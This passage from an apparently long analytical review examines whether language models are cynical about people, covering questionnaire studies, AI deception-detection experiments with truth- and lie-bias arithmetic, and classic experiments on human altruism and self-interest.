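which is more than half the standard deviation among the adults (0.73). The score for safe is the most relevant to people, but only one of its six statements is about cooperation. Moving from "disagree" to "agree" on the cut-throat statement lowers that score by half a point.

Rewording all 18 statements changed the scale averages by only 0.15 points on average, so the models were not just repeating answers tied to the published wording. Context had more influence. Telling a model it was a philosopher made no difference, but scores on all four beliefs rose after two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages of free conversation. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care raised the scores for safe and alive. A low score that largely disappears after a conversation is weak evidence of a settled view, by the narrow definition of belief adopted at the start.

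Stable answers also don't guarantee that a questionnaire measures the same thing in models as in people. People who agree that most things are good usually disagree that the world is dangerous, which is why researchers add such answers into one score. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) looked for such patterns in models' answers to human questionnaires and found largely arbitrary ones that were very different from those in people. According to a summary by the research site OpenTrain, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* reached a similar conclusion after testing 56 models on personality and risk preferences alongside large human samples. Neither result is specific to the PI-18, but both are reasons to look at a model's answers to individual statements before trusting the total.

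Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge limits in their human sample. The 5,171 adults chose to take part, most lived in the United States, and they answered in English. The models also share much of their training data, so eight that lean the same way are weaker evidence than eight unrelated models would be.

### Llama before and after post-training

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the PI-18 to the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and to its post-trained version. The base model scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, and just below it for enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower than the base model for good, safe and alive, which put it below the human range on all three. It scored about the same as the base model for enticing. They suggest that learning to refuse harmful requests may have made the model's view more negative, but they had only one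 pair of models and could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

The base model's answers varied so much that the researchers had it complete the questionnaire 20 times instead of ten. Their comparison treats its scores as an outlook, but a simpler possibility is that the model had no view and tended to continue the text with "Agree". The published statements and scoring rules let us calculate the scores this tendency would produce. The human range below is one standard deviation either side of the mean, as in the researchers' charts.

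| Belief | Human mean | Human range | Score for answering "Agree" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 | 2.6 or 2.8 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 | 2.7 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 | 3.4 |

(The score for good depends on which two of the alive statements it includes.)

A program that agreed with every statement would score within the human range for safe and alive, at its lower edge or just inside it for good, and below it for enticing. The base model scored much the same, but this doesn't prove that it was merely agreeing. Its answers to individual statements would help show whether it was, because a model that agrees both that the world is "pretty safe" and that it is "a dangerous place" has no real outlook.

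Either way, the post-trained Llama scored below the range on three of the four beliefs. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one adult in six would score that low on any one belief. It is unclear whether post-training turned a normal outlook into a gloomy one or gave the model an outlook for the first time.

### Questions about human nature itself

The second questionnaire that Lopez-Sola and colleagues used, which builds on the work of the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera, does cover human nature. Three of its 42 questions are about whether people have innate moral inclinations, whether human nature can change, and how complicated it is. The options for the first are an inclination towards empathy, cooperation and care, and one towards selfishness, aggression and disregard for others. The model may choose both.

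At least some models must have sometimes chosen the second option, because the prompt about mindfulness and care made that choice less common. This is weak evidence of cynicism, because a model that picks both has described people as capable of kindness and cruelty, which hardly anyone would dispute. Choosing only selfishness would be cynical, so researchers would need to count how often a model does that.

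Another question is about how people treat each other in families, friendships, workplaces and communities. The choices are that people generally get what they deserve, that "exploitation and mistreatment are the norm", or that there is no pattern. None fits the view that most people treat each other decently whether or not they have earned it. On some other topics, all eight models gave the same answers: that political and economic systems are unfair, which is a judgement about institutions, but also that cooperation is preferable to competition and that life is worth affirming.

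This questionnaire has no human norms, so nobody can say whether the models' answers are darker than most people's. The PI-18 has a large human sample but, unlike this questionnaire, hardly mentions human conduct.

### Less trusting is not the same as wrong

Even with good norms and better questions, a gap between a model and the public would be only part of the model's error. Where an answer can be true or false, the whole error is

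model − truth = (model − public) + (public − truth)

A survey comparison measures only the first bracket. The second is how wrong the public is.

Public pessimism doesn't excuse a pessimistic model, because if people are too gloomy about one another, a model that is gloomier still is even further from the truth. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would return a lost umbrella, that the public's average estimate is 45, and that a model's is 40 (all invented figures). The model is 5 points below the public but 20 points below the truth.

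When the public is too optimistic about people, a model that trusts them less can be accurate or still too optimistic. The public predicted that 73 per cent of the empty wallets would be reported, but the measured rate was 46 per cent. A model that predicted 60 per cent would be 13 points less trusting than the public and still 14 points too optimistic. A model that matches the public exactly, as Claude Opus 5 nearly did on three of the PI-18's beliefs, could share all the public's mistakes.

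Many of the statements in these surveys have no true value to put into the formula. Nobody can measure whether "most things in life are kind of boring", and the PI-18's instructions include the sentence "There are no wrong answers." A low score on such statements can show that a model is gloomier than its human comparison group, but not that it is mistaken about people.

Wrightsman's statement about the instructor's mistake allows a better test, like the paired questions about blood donation. Researchers could ask a model how many students would report the mistake and how many their fellow students think would, then check the first answer against a count and the second against a survey. If the second answer matches the survey but the first is lower than the count, the model accurately predicts students' opinions of one another but underestimates their honesty.

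## Tests in which a model judges whether someone is lying

A judgment about whether someone is lying is easier to check than an opinion about people in general, provided the researcher knows whether the speaker lied. Psychologists have long tested people by showing them recordings or written statements and asking which are lies. Researchers now give the same material to language models and count how often a model labels honest statements as lies or lies as honest.

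### Truth bias and lie bias

In these studies, a judge's truth bias is the share of statements the judge calls truthful, whether or not they are. A judge above 50 per cent is truth-biased, and one below 50 is lie-biased. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models. The people called 59 to 64 per cent of the statements truthful and were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

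The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this tendency with truth-default theory. It holds that most communication is honest and that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Believing by default lets some liars through, but it is usually correct. Constant doubt would also take effort and strain relationships, as David Markowitz says in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*

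The 50 per cent threshold for truth bias makes sense only if half the statements are lies. Suppose 90 of 100 statements are truthful and a judge believes 70 of the 100. The judge is truth-biased by the usual definition, but its signed error is 70 − 90, or −20 points, which means it is too suspicious.

Researchers also don't always know who lied. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies from words. Only about 12 per cent used statements that someone could fully verify. With court testimony, for example, researchers may infer who lied from the verdict. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on material that included trial interviews, where accuracy reached nearly 80 per cent. That score may partly reflect how often the models agreed with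 the courts.

### Models that believed almost everything

The models in Markowitz and Hancock's study, which included GPT-4 and an early version of Google's Bard, called 67 to 99 per cent of the statements truthful, depending largely on how the question was worded. They called 99 per cent truthful after a neutral question and 67 per cent when the prompt said that half the statements were lies.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, gave eight newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked about each review in three ways, for a total of 4,800 judgments. Their main comparison paired three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with three other models from the same companies. On average, the reasoning models called 59 per cent of the reviews truthful, and the others 71 per cent.

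| Reviews called truthful (%) | Neutral question | Question mentions deception | Prompt says half are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 |

Barkett and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning interrupts the tendency to believe. The two DeepSeek models don't fit this explanation, because the reasoning model was more likely to judge statements true. Barkett and colleagues also say the reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but the models' 59 per cent is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

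Lower truth bias doesn't always make a model more accurate. When the question mentioned deception, o3 called about half the reviews truthful, and its accuracy was 74.5 per cent. The same wording made Claude 3.7 Sonnet call far fewer reviews truthful, but its accuracy fell from 69.5 to 59.5 per cent.

### Trusting about friends, suspicious in interrogations

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people speaking. When people described their feelings about friends, Gemini called 71.7 per cent of the statements truthful and was right 57.7 per cent of the time. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be cheats and liars. Giving Gemini a persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, did not meaningfully change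 its accuracy or bias.

How badly such suspicion affects a judge's score depends on how many people are lying:

accuracy = share of lies × accuracy on lies + share of truths × accuracy on truths

Suppose a judge calls 80 per cent of all statements lies, picking them at random. The judge is then right about 80 per cent of the lies and 20 per cent of the truths. If half the statements are lies, accuracy is

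0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 per cent

and if one statement in ten is a lie, it is

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent

Like the first judge, a judge who called 80 per cent of statements truthful at random could not tell a lie from the truth. This judge would also score 50 per cent on the balanced set, but 74 per cent on the other.

A judge who calls every statement a lie is right only as often as people lie, so such a judge scores very low when most people are honest. Gemini came close to this in one study, where it correctly judged 85.8 per cent of the lies and 19.5 per cent of the truths, according to Higley. At those rates, its accuracy would be 53 per cent if half the statements were lies and 26 per cent if one in ten were. When Markowitz and Levine used a more realistic mix of truths and lies, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent, on interviews where people score over 70 per cent.

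### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 written statements. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each prompt included the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the model also received relevant passages from the theory's literature, but these passages did not improve accuracy.

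Over 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time and called 58.3 per cent of the statements truthful, which counts as truth bias by the usual definition. But 416 of the 700 statements, or 59.4 per cent, were truthful, so the models underestimated the share of truthful statements by about 1 point.

The small average error combines two large errors in opposite directions. Without the extra passages, the models called about 79 per cent of the hotel reviews truthful, when half were (an error of +29 points). In the larger set of cheating interviews, they called about 40 per cent of the denials truthful, when 84 per cent were (an error of −44 points). Like Gemini, these models were too trusting with one kind of material and far too suspicious with another.

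The instructions mattered just as much. The models called 88 per cent of all statements truthful when the instructions were based on truth-default theory, but only 32 per cent when they were based on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check. The table compares the two theories on the larger set of cheating interviews, again without the extra passages. The last column averages the accuracy on truths and the accuracy on lies, which gives the score each theory would get if half the students had lied.

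| Theory in the prompt | Accuracy on truths (%) | Accuracy on lies (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy if half had lied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 84.6 | 16.7 | 73.7 | 51 |
| Verifiability approach | 24.2 | 75.0 | 32.4 | 50 |

The models scored more than twice as well with truth-default theory, but only because most of the students were honest. With either theory, the models could not tell the liars from the honest students. Only 18 of the 112 students had lied, so the figures for lies are rough.

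Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, measures these two things separately. Let H be the share of lies that the judge calls lies, F the share of truths that the judge calls lies, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the judge tells lies from truths, and is 0 for a judge who can't tell them apart. The second, c, measures how reluctant the judge is to call something a lie. It is 0 for a judge with no leaning either way and negative for a suspicious one. In the cheating interviews, d′ was about 0.05 under truth-default theory and −0.03 under the verifiability approach, while c fell from 0.99 to −0.69. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how models refuse unsafe requests.

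Every prompt contained a theory of how liars behave, so this test can't show how suspicious the models are without one. A different set of seven theories could have produced a different average.

Instructions probably matter so much because words alone give little evidence of lying, so the verdict depends mostly on what the judge assumes beforehand. In Loconte and colleagues' review, programs that classify statements as lies or truths averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy on balanced sets, and the adoption of large language models had not raised this.

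### Three sources of a suspicious verdict

A model that accuses too many people may overestimate how common lying is, which is prevalence cynicism. It may instead have a low threshold for accusing, because it treats a missed lie as worse than a false accusation. Or it may be reacting to cues in the setting, such as an interviewer's hostile questions, that are weak evidence of whether the person lied.

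A model can have a low threshold for judging that someone is lying without having a low opinion of people. Similarly, the lender described earlier could correctly expect most borrowers to repay and still have reason to refuse them all.

People also have a threshold for calling someone a liar. The behavioural scientist Nils Köbis says in Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* that accusing somebody of lying takes "a lot of courage and evidence". *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people distrust a lie-detection system more when it is more certain that someone is lying. Some of the human truth bias may therefore be reluctance to accuse others rather than trust in them.

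A judge who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should accuse when

odds of a lie × strength of the evidence > cost of a false accusation ÷ cost of a missed lie

Before the judge considers a statement, the odds that it is a lie are the share of lies divided by the share of truths. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely a liar is than an honest person to make that statement in that setting. Doubling the odds has the same effect on the verdicts as halving the weight the judge gives to avoiding a false accusation, so verdicts alone can't show which of the two made a model suspicious.

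Researchers can find out why a model accuses too many people by stating in the prompt what share of people lied and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 50 of 100 students lied and a model accuses 80 (these figures are invented). The researchers then tell it that half the students lied and that accusing an honest student is as bad as believing a liar. If it still accuses 80, it is probably misreading the evidence, and they can check whether moving the same words to a friendlier setting lowers the number. If it now accuses about 50, they can run the test again, telling it only that the two mistakes are equally bad. If it goes back to accusing 80, it was assuming that more students lie than do. If it stays near 50, its assumption about lying was sound, but its threshold for accusing was too low.

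Barkett and colleagues did part of this in their third prompt, which told the model that half the reviews were deceptive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still called 61 per cent of them deceptive, so a mistaken base rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the prompt gave only one base rate and didn't mention the consequences of wrong judgments. If a model judges one statement at a time and isn't told the mix of lies and truths, changing that mix would change its score but not how readily it calls a statement a lie.

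A model may also misuse a base rate it has. If it gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being a lie when half of all statements are lies, it should give the same statement a 31 per cent chance when only one in ten is a lie, because the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9 and the final odds from 4:1 to 4:9. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions made this kind of adjustment when judging whether a human or an AI had written German texts. The base models adjusted too little and most of the post-trained ones too much. If the same is true of judgments about lying, a post-trained model that is told lies are rare may become too trusting, so researchers should test models with several base rates.

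### Loans and babysitters

Many decisions about trust don't involve spotting a lie. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 1,000 people judged someone from a short description in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, the study of loans and babysitting mentioned earlier. They also rated a senior manager and decided how much to donate to a new charity and how many days of a guided trip to join.

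The models reacted more strongly to the descriptions than people did. Describing the manager as having high rather than low integrity raised the models' scores by 3.2 points on average, and people's by 1.3. The description of a borrower's integrity had no clear effect on people's loan decisions but affected those of all five models. People who rated someone as competent also tended to rate them as kind and honest, whereas the models' ratings of these traits were less closely linked.

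The same models reacted as strongly to a good description as to a bad one, so their strong reaction to a bad one isn't cynicism. A model that lends 2,000 pounds to people described as dishonest and 10,000 to people described as honest may trust borrowers as much on average as a person who lends everybody 6,000 (again invented figures). Which of them is right depends on how well such descriptions predict repayment. The people in this experiment were fictional, so there is no actual repayment rate to use as a reference value. A lender's records of past borrowers could provide one.

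Such records should also show repayment by group. Most of the models suggested lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, and their decisions varied more with age, sex and religion than people's did. If men and women repaid equally often, a model could trust women too little and men too much and still have an average signed error of zero.

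## Experiments on why people behave well

Counting returned wallets or honest statements shows how people act but not why, so it can't settle whether a model is cynical about motives. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but researchers can set up a choice in which people with different motives would act differently, and then count what people do.

### The thesis that everyone is selfish

Psychological egoism is the most sweeping form of motive cynicism. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, defines it as the view that self-interest is the only thing anyone can pursue as an end in itself. Egoists accept that people sometimes want to help others, but think they want it only as a means to something for themselves. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist would say Pam ultimately wanted some benefit for herself,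 whether or not she knew it.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the best-known objection in 1726. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone whose welfare improves when she plays hockey. Butler's argument is that it wouldn't improve unless she already wanted to play hockey for its own sake, so she must want something besides her own welfare. Likewise, Jim's safety could hardly please Pam if she had been indifferent to it.

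Many philosophers think Butler's argument refutes psychological hedonism, but Stewart (2020), in *Butler's Argument Against Psychological Hedonism*, argues that it fails. One difficulty is that some pleasures don't depend on an earlier desire. A man who has never wanted a massage may enjoy his first one and book another purely for the pleasure. Also, wanting to play hockey for its own sake isn't altruism. Butler's argument does show that an act isn't selfish merely because the person enjoys having done it, but not that anyone acts out of concern for others.

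Egoists also argue that everything people do comes from their own motives and must therefore be selfish. Feinberg answers that this confuses whose motive it is with what the motive aims at. A nurse's wish to comfort a patient is the nurse's own, but it isn't selfish, because it aims at the patient's comfort.

Feinberg's other criticism, as Fieser (2001) labels it in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, is that egoism is unfalsifiable. If Pam runs out of the building alone, the egoist can say she was saving herself; if she goes back for Jim, that she was avoiding guilt; and if she never tells anyone, that she was enjoying her secret pride. A thesis that fits every possible act can't provide a reference value, because the value would be 100 per cent selfish for both a town of saints and a town of thieves. It also stops being an unflattering view of people, because if "selfish" describes Pam whether she rescues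 Jim or leaves him, the word means only that she did what she was motivated to do.

Experiments can test egoism once its defenders specify the benefit they think helpers want, such as relieving their own distress or avoiding an awkward refusal. People who help only for that benefit should stop helping when they can get it more easily another way.

### Walking away from someone in pain

The American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried this in 1981 with 44 female students. Each watched what she believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The researchers then asked whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students would have to watch all ten rounds of shocks if they refused, while the others could leave after the first two. The researchers also used a questionnaire to make Elaine's interests and values seem similar to or different from the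 student's own, because they expected people to feel more empathy for someone like themselves.

A student who can leave has little reason to help if she wants only to end her own distress, but if she wants Elaine's pain to stop, being able to leave doesn't change her reason to help.

| Agreed to take Elaine's place (%) | Had to keep watching | Could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 64 | 18 |
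| Elaine seemed similar | 82 | 91 |

When Elaine seemed different from them, seven students (64 per cent) helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but only two (18 per cent) helped if they could leave, as the egoist would predict. When she seemed similar, nearly all of them helped even if they could leave. Each group had only 11 students.

An egoist can reply that a student who felt for Elaine may have taken the shocks because she expected to feel guilty if she left. Batson and his colleagues tested this explanation in 1988 by giving some participants an excuse not to help, such as the information that most people before them had refused. The excuse should have reduced any guilt, but participants who felt strong empathy mostly helped anyway. This is good evidence that guilt isn't the whole explanation. The egoist could still propose another selfish benefit, which researchers would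 then have to test, so experiments can rule out particular selfish explanations but not all of them.

### Choosing not to know

Kuang, Dana and Weber (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked whether fairness in dictator games reflects concern for the other person. In their basic game, the dictator could take 6 dollars and leave the recipient 1, or take 5 and leave the recipient 5. Of the 19 dictators, 14 (about 74 per cent) chose the equal split.

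In another version, dictators knew what they would get but not what the recipient would. The recipient's amounts were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking 6 dollars would leave the recipient 5. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, for free. About 44 per cent didn't click. When the amounts were in fact the same as before, only 38 per cent of dictators (6 of 16) made the fair choice.

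Concern for the recipient's earnings can't easily explain this. A dictator who picks the equal split in the basic game gives up 1 dollar so that the recipient gets 4 more. In the hidden version, the same dictator could click and then make whichever choice leaves the recipient 5 dollars. The average payoffs would be:

- click, then choose fairly: dictator (6 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.50, recipient 5
- don't click, take 6 dollars: dictator 6, recipient (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3

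Clicking therefore costs the dictator an average of 50 cents and gains the recipient an average of 2 dollars. This is the same rate as in the basic game, 1 dollar for every 4. Someone who was willing to pay that rate there should be willing to pay it here, unless they were fair partly to avoid knowingly being unfair.

Dictators were also much more likely to choose selfishly when two of them decided together and the recipient lost out only if both chose the selfish option, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. This is odd too, because a dictator's choice changes nothing if the other chooses fairly, and has the same effect as in the basic game if the other chooses selfishly. The difference is that neither dictator alone is to blame when the recipient loses out.

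Perhaps some people didn't click because they were confused or couldn't be bothered. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), Larson and Capra repeated the hidden version with controls for alternative explanations and confirmed the original result. They also used a double-blind procedure, which makes it less likely that dictators were just trying to impress the experimenter.

Of the four main experiments here, this one best supports a cynical view. Even so, more than a third of the dictators chose fairly when they could easily have avoided learning what the recipient would get. Those who avoided learning it weren't purely greedy either, because someone who cares only about money can look at the recipient's payoff and take the 6 dollars anyway.

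### Avoiding a fundraiser

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment on door-to-door charity collection, a more familiar setting for most people than a laboratory. Collectors went to 7,668 households near Chicago, some raising money for a well-known local children's hospital and others for a hurricane research centre in another state.

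Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box people could tick if they didn't want the collector to disturb them. If warned, people who like giving should make sure they are at home or send the money another way, and those who give because they find it hard to refuse should stay away or tick the box.

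Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. That share was 9 per cent lower with the plain flyer and 23 per cent lower with the flyer with the box. About 12 per cent of households ticked the box for the hospital and 10 per cent for the research centre. The plain flyer didn't change how many households gave. The box reduced the number of givers by 28 per cent for the hospital, from about 7 per cent of households, and by 40 per cent for the research centre, from about 5 per cent. Almost all the reduction was in gifts of 10 dollars or less.

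These reductions are somewhat uncertain. Across both charities, the share of households that gave fell by 1.95 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. For the hospital alone, the raw share of givers was higher with the box (7.9 per cent) than without a flyer (6.8 per cent), and the reduction appears only after adjusting for the collector, day and area. The adjustment is reasonable, because the researchers didn't run every version on every day and giving fell during the financial crisis that autumn.

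Some people may have been happy to give but unwilling to spend time with a collector. DellaVigna and colleagues answer that such people could have given by post or online after seeing the flyer, and only one household did, giving 25 dollars. This counts against the explanation for people who would have made larger gifts, but less so for those who would have given 5 dollars, which many people wouldn't think worth mailing.

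The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of giving to their data, and estimated that refusing a collector in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the collector came for the hospital and $1.44 when the collector came for the research centre. They estimated that about three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given without any pressure, but that only about half were glad of the visit, partly because pressure made some people give more than they wanted to.

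The estimate of three quarters may be too favourable. The fitted model implies that the box should have lowered the share of households giving to the hospital only from 6.7 to 6.3 per cent, but the measured share fell from 7.2 to 5.2. The model also implies that only about a third of households noticed the flyer. If so, pressure must have mattered a lot to those households, because their behaviour alone reduced the overall share giving by 28 per cent.

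### Caring about the books or about giving them

A donor may also give because giving feels good, which economists call warm glow. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, separated this motive from concern for what the gift achieves. They paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had burned. Each student made six decisions. In each one, a foundation would spend a set sum on books for the child, and the student could add any part of 40 or 46 dollars and keep the rest. No one else was giving these children books. The sums differed between decisions, and the researchers carried out one of the six. The average gift was 20.82 dollars.

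If the foundation gives an extra dollar, a student who cares only about the pleasure of giving should give as much as before. A student who cares only about the child's books should treat that dollar like an extra dollar of her own, because she can cut her gift and keep the difference. When the foundation was giving little, students who had an extra dollar of their own gave about 32 cents of it. A student who cares only about the books would therefore respond to the foundation's extra dollar by cutting her gift by about 68 cents, so that the total spent on the books rises by about 32 cents.

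| Foundation's gift rises from | Expected cut per extra dollar if students care only about the books | Expected cut if they care only about giving | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 to $10 | 68 cents | 0 | 64 cents |
| $28 to $34 | 64 cents | 0 | 42 cents |

When the child would otherwise get very few books, the students behaved almost exactly as if they cared only about the books. When the child was already getting plenty, they cut their gifts by less than people who cared only about the books would have, which suggests that some of them also enjoyed giving. The difference between 64 and 42 cents is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013).

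In another comparison, the foundation gave 6 dollars more and the student had 6 dollars less to start with. A student who cared only about the books would have cut their gift by the full 6 dollars. Students cut it by 97 per cent of that amount at the low level and 82 per cent at the high level. An experiment at the low level alone would have suggested that they didn't care about warm glow.

To weigh the two motives, the researchers assumed that each student tried to maximise

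(1 − α − β) ln(money kept) + α ln(total spent on books) + β ln(own gift)

where ln, the natural logarithm, makes each further dollar matter less than the one before. The weight on the books, α, came out at 0.594, and the weight on giving, β, at 0.021. Warm glow therefore made up 0.021 ÷ (0.594 + 0.021), or about 3 per cent, of the students' generosity.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also estimated the weights separately for 78 of the students. Of these, 37 cared only about the books, 33 cared about both and 8 cared only about giving. The mean share of warm glow across these students was 21 per cent but the median was under 3, so even for one group of students and one charity, the share depends on how it is averaged.

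Students who cared about the books would be pleased to know that a child had something to read, whoever paid for the books, but only because they wanted the child to have them. This is Butler's point again. An egoist might say that these students were still after their own pleasure, but by that standard any fulfilled wish would be selfish.

A more practical objection is that almost anyone would feel for a child who has just lost a home, and that the students were giving away money they had just received. The researchers accept that the weights may differ for other causes, such as donations to one's old university.

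### How far people overestimate self-interest

People tend to be too cynical when they guess one another's motives. Miller and Ratner (1998) asked American students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for 15 dollars. About 63 per cent were willing to give for nothing and 73 per cent for the money. When other students guessed these figures, their average guesses were about 33 and 62 per cent. They expected payment to raise willingness by 29 percentage points, but the actual increase was 10.

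Miller and Ratner also found that people overestimated how much self-interest shapes opinions. For example, people overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers differ over smoking restrictions. FORRT's *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest* lists one replication, the 2021 study *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, whose results on blood donation appear earlier. The replication succeeded for both blood donation and smoking policy.

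People may not like to admit that 15 dollars would persuade them to give blood. If so, payment matters more than they said, and the guesses were less cynical than they look. The smoking result is harder to explain this way, because smokers and non-smokers only gave their opinion of a policy, without saying whether self-interest had influenced it.

*Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) discusses Miller's later proposal that people share a pseudo-scientific folk theory about the power of self-interest. Miller argued that this theory also affects how people explain their own behavior. Someone who volunteers out of compassion may say she does it to get out of the house, because that sounds more sensible. Asking people why they behaved well can therefore make them seem more selfish than they are, whereas asking what they did usually makes them seem better.

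### What a model would have to get wrong

The results are easier to compare as the share of good conduct that remained when the researchers weakened or removed a selfish reason for it:

share that remained = rate without the selfish reason ÷ rate with it

| Selfish reason for behaving well | Rate with it (%) | Rate without it (%) | Share that remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the sight of Elaine's pain, when she seemed different | 64 | 18 | 29 |
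| Avoiding the sight of Elaine's pain, when she seemed similar | 82 | 91 | 111 |
| Not wanting to be knowingly unfair | 74 | 38 | 51 |
| Not wanting to refuse a collector for the hospital | 7.2 | 5.2 | 72 |
| Not wanting to refuse a collector for the research centre | 4.6 | 2.7 | 60 |
| Earning 15 dollars for blood (stated willingness) | 73 | 63 | 86 |

These percentages don't measure how many people are altruists. Some other selfish motive may explain some of the good behaviour that remained, and the two figures for the collectors include households that never noticed the flyer. But the last column would show zeros if the named reason were the only one, and every figure would be about 100 if it never mattered. People's motives are evidently mixed, and the mix varies with the situation. The same researchers measured both 29 and 111 per cent in one experiment by changing only how similar Elaine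 seemed to the participants.

It is therefore wrong to claim that donors give only to avoid embarrassment, or that embarrassment has nothing to do with it. It is correct to say that some people give because a collector is standing at the door. No experiment could show that a model was wrong about why a particular householder made a particular donation.

One can still measure a model's error by asking it for both rates in an experiment, calculating the share it expects to remain, and subtracting the measured share. Miller and Ratner's students expected 53 per cent (33 ÷ 62) of the willingness to give blood to remain without payment. The measured share was 86 per cent, so their error was −33 points. A model with similar errors across many experiments would be cynical about motives, even if it correctly predicted how many people give blood when paid. A model that expected 95 per cent of the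 fair choices to remain in Kuang and colleagues' hidden version would be too kind by 44 points.

The experiments would have to cover several selfish reasons, because a model might be right about embarrassment and wrong about money. They would also have to include cases where most of the good conduct disappears, as it did when Elaine seemed different, so that a model that always guesses that half of it disappears doesn't look cynical.

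## Studies of the motives models ascribe to people

The experiments on motive changed people's situations and recorded what they did. Researchers who study language models have mostly used a simpler method, describing an act and asking the model why the person did it. The most detailed example is Wu and Shi's whistleblower study, which also examined whether one model's internal state matched its answers.

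### A doctor who reports a fraud

In the scenario, Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills an insurer for services nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

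The human ratings came from an earlier study by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. They recruited 125 respondents through a university mailing list and a popular-psychology website, and 742 through an online panel. They presented the story to the smaller sample as a recent event on their own team, and to the larger sample as something they had heard about later.

The table shows how far the models' ratings lay above or below the human ones when Dr Bauer reported the fraud.

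| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | within 0.4 either way; +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
| Intent to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

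(Gemma's range for intent to harm also covers the doctor who kept quiet.)

All ten models rated the doctor who reported as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Wu and Shi call this pattern "charitable by default", but it doesn't extend to the doctor who kept quiet. Gemma rated him below the human average on all four motives, by 0.37 points for duty and 0.85 for concern.

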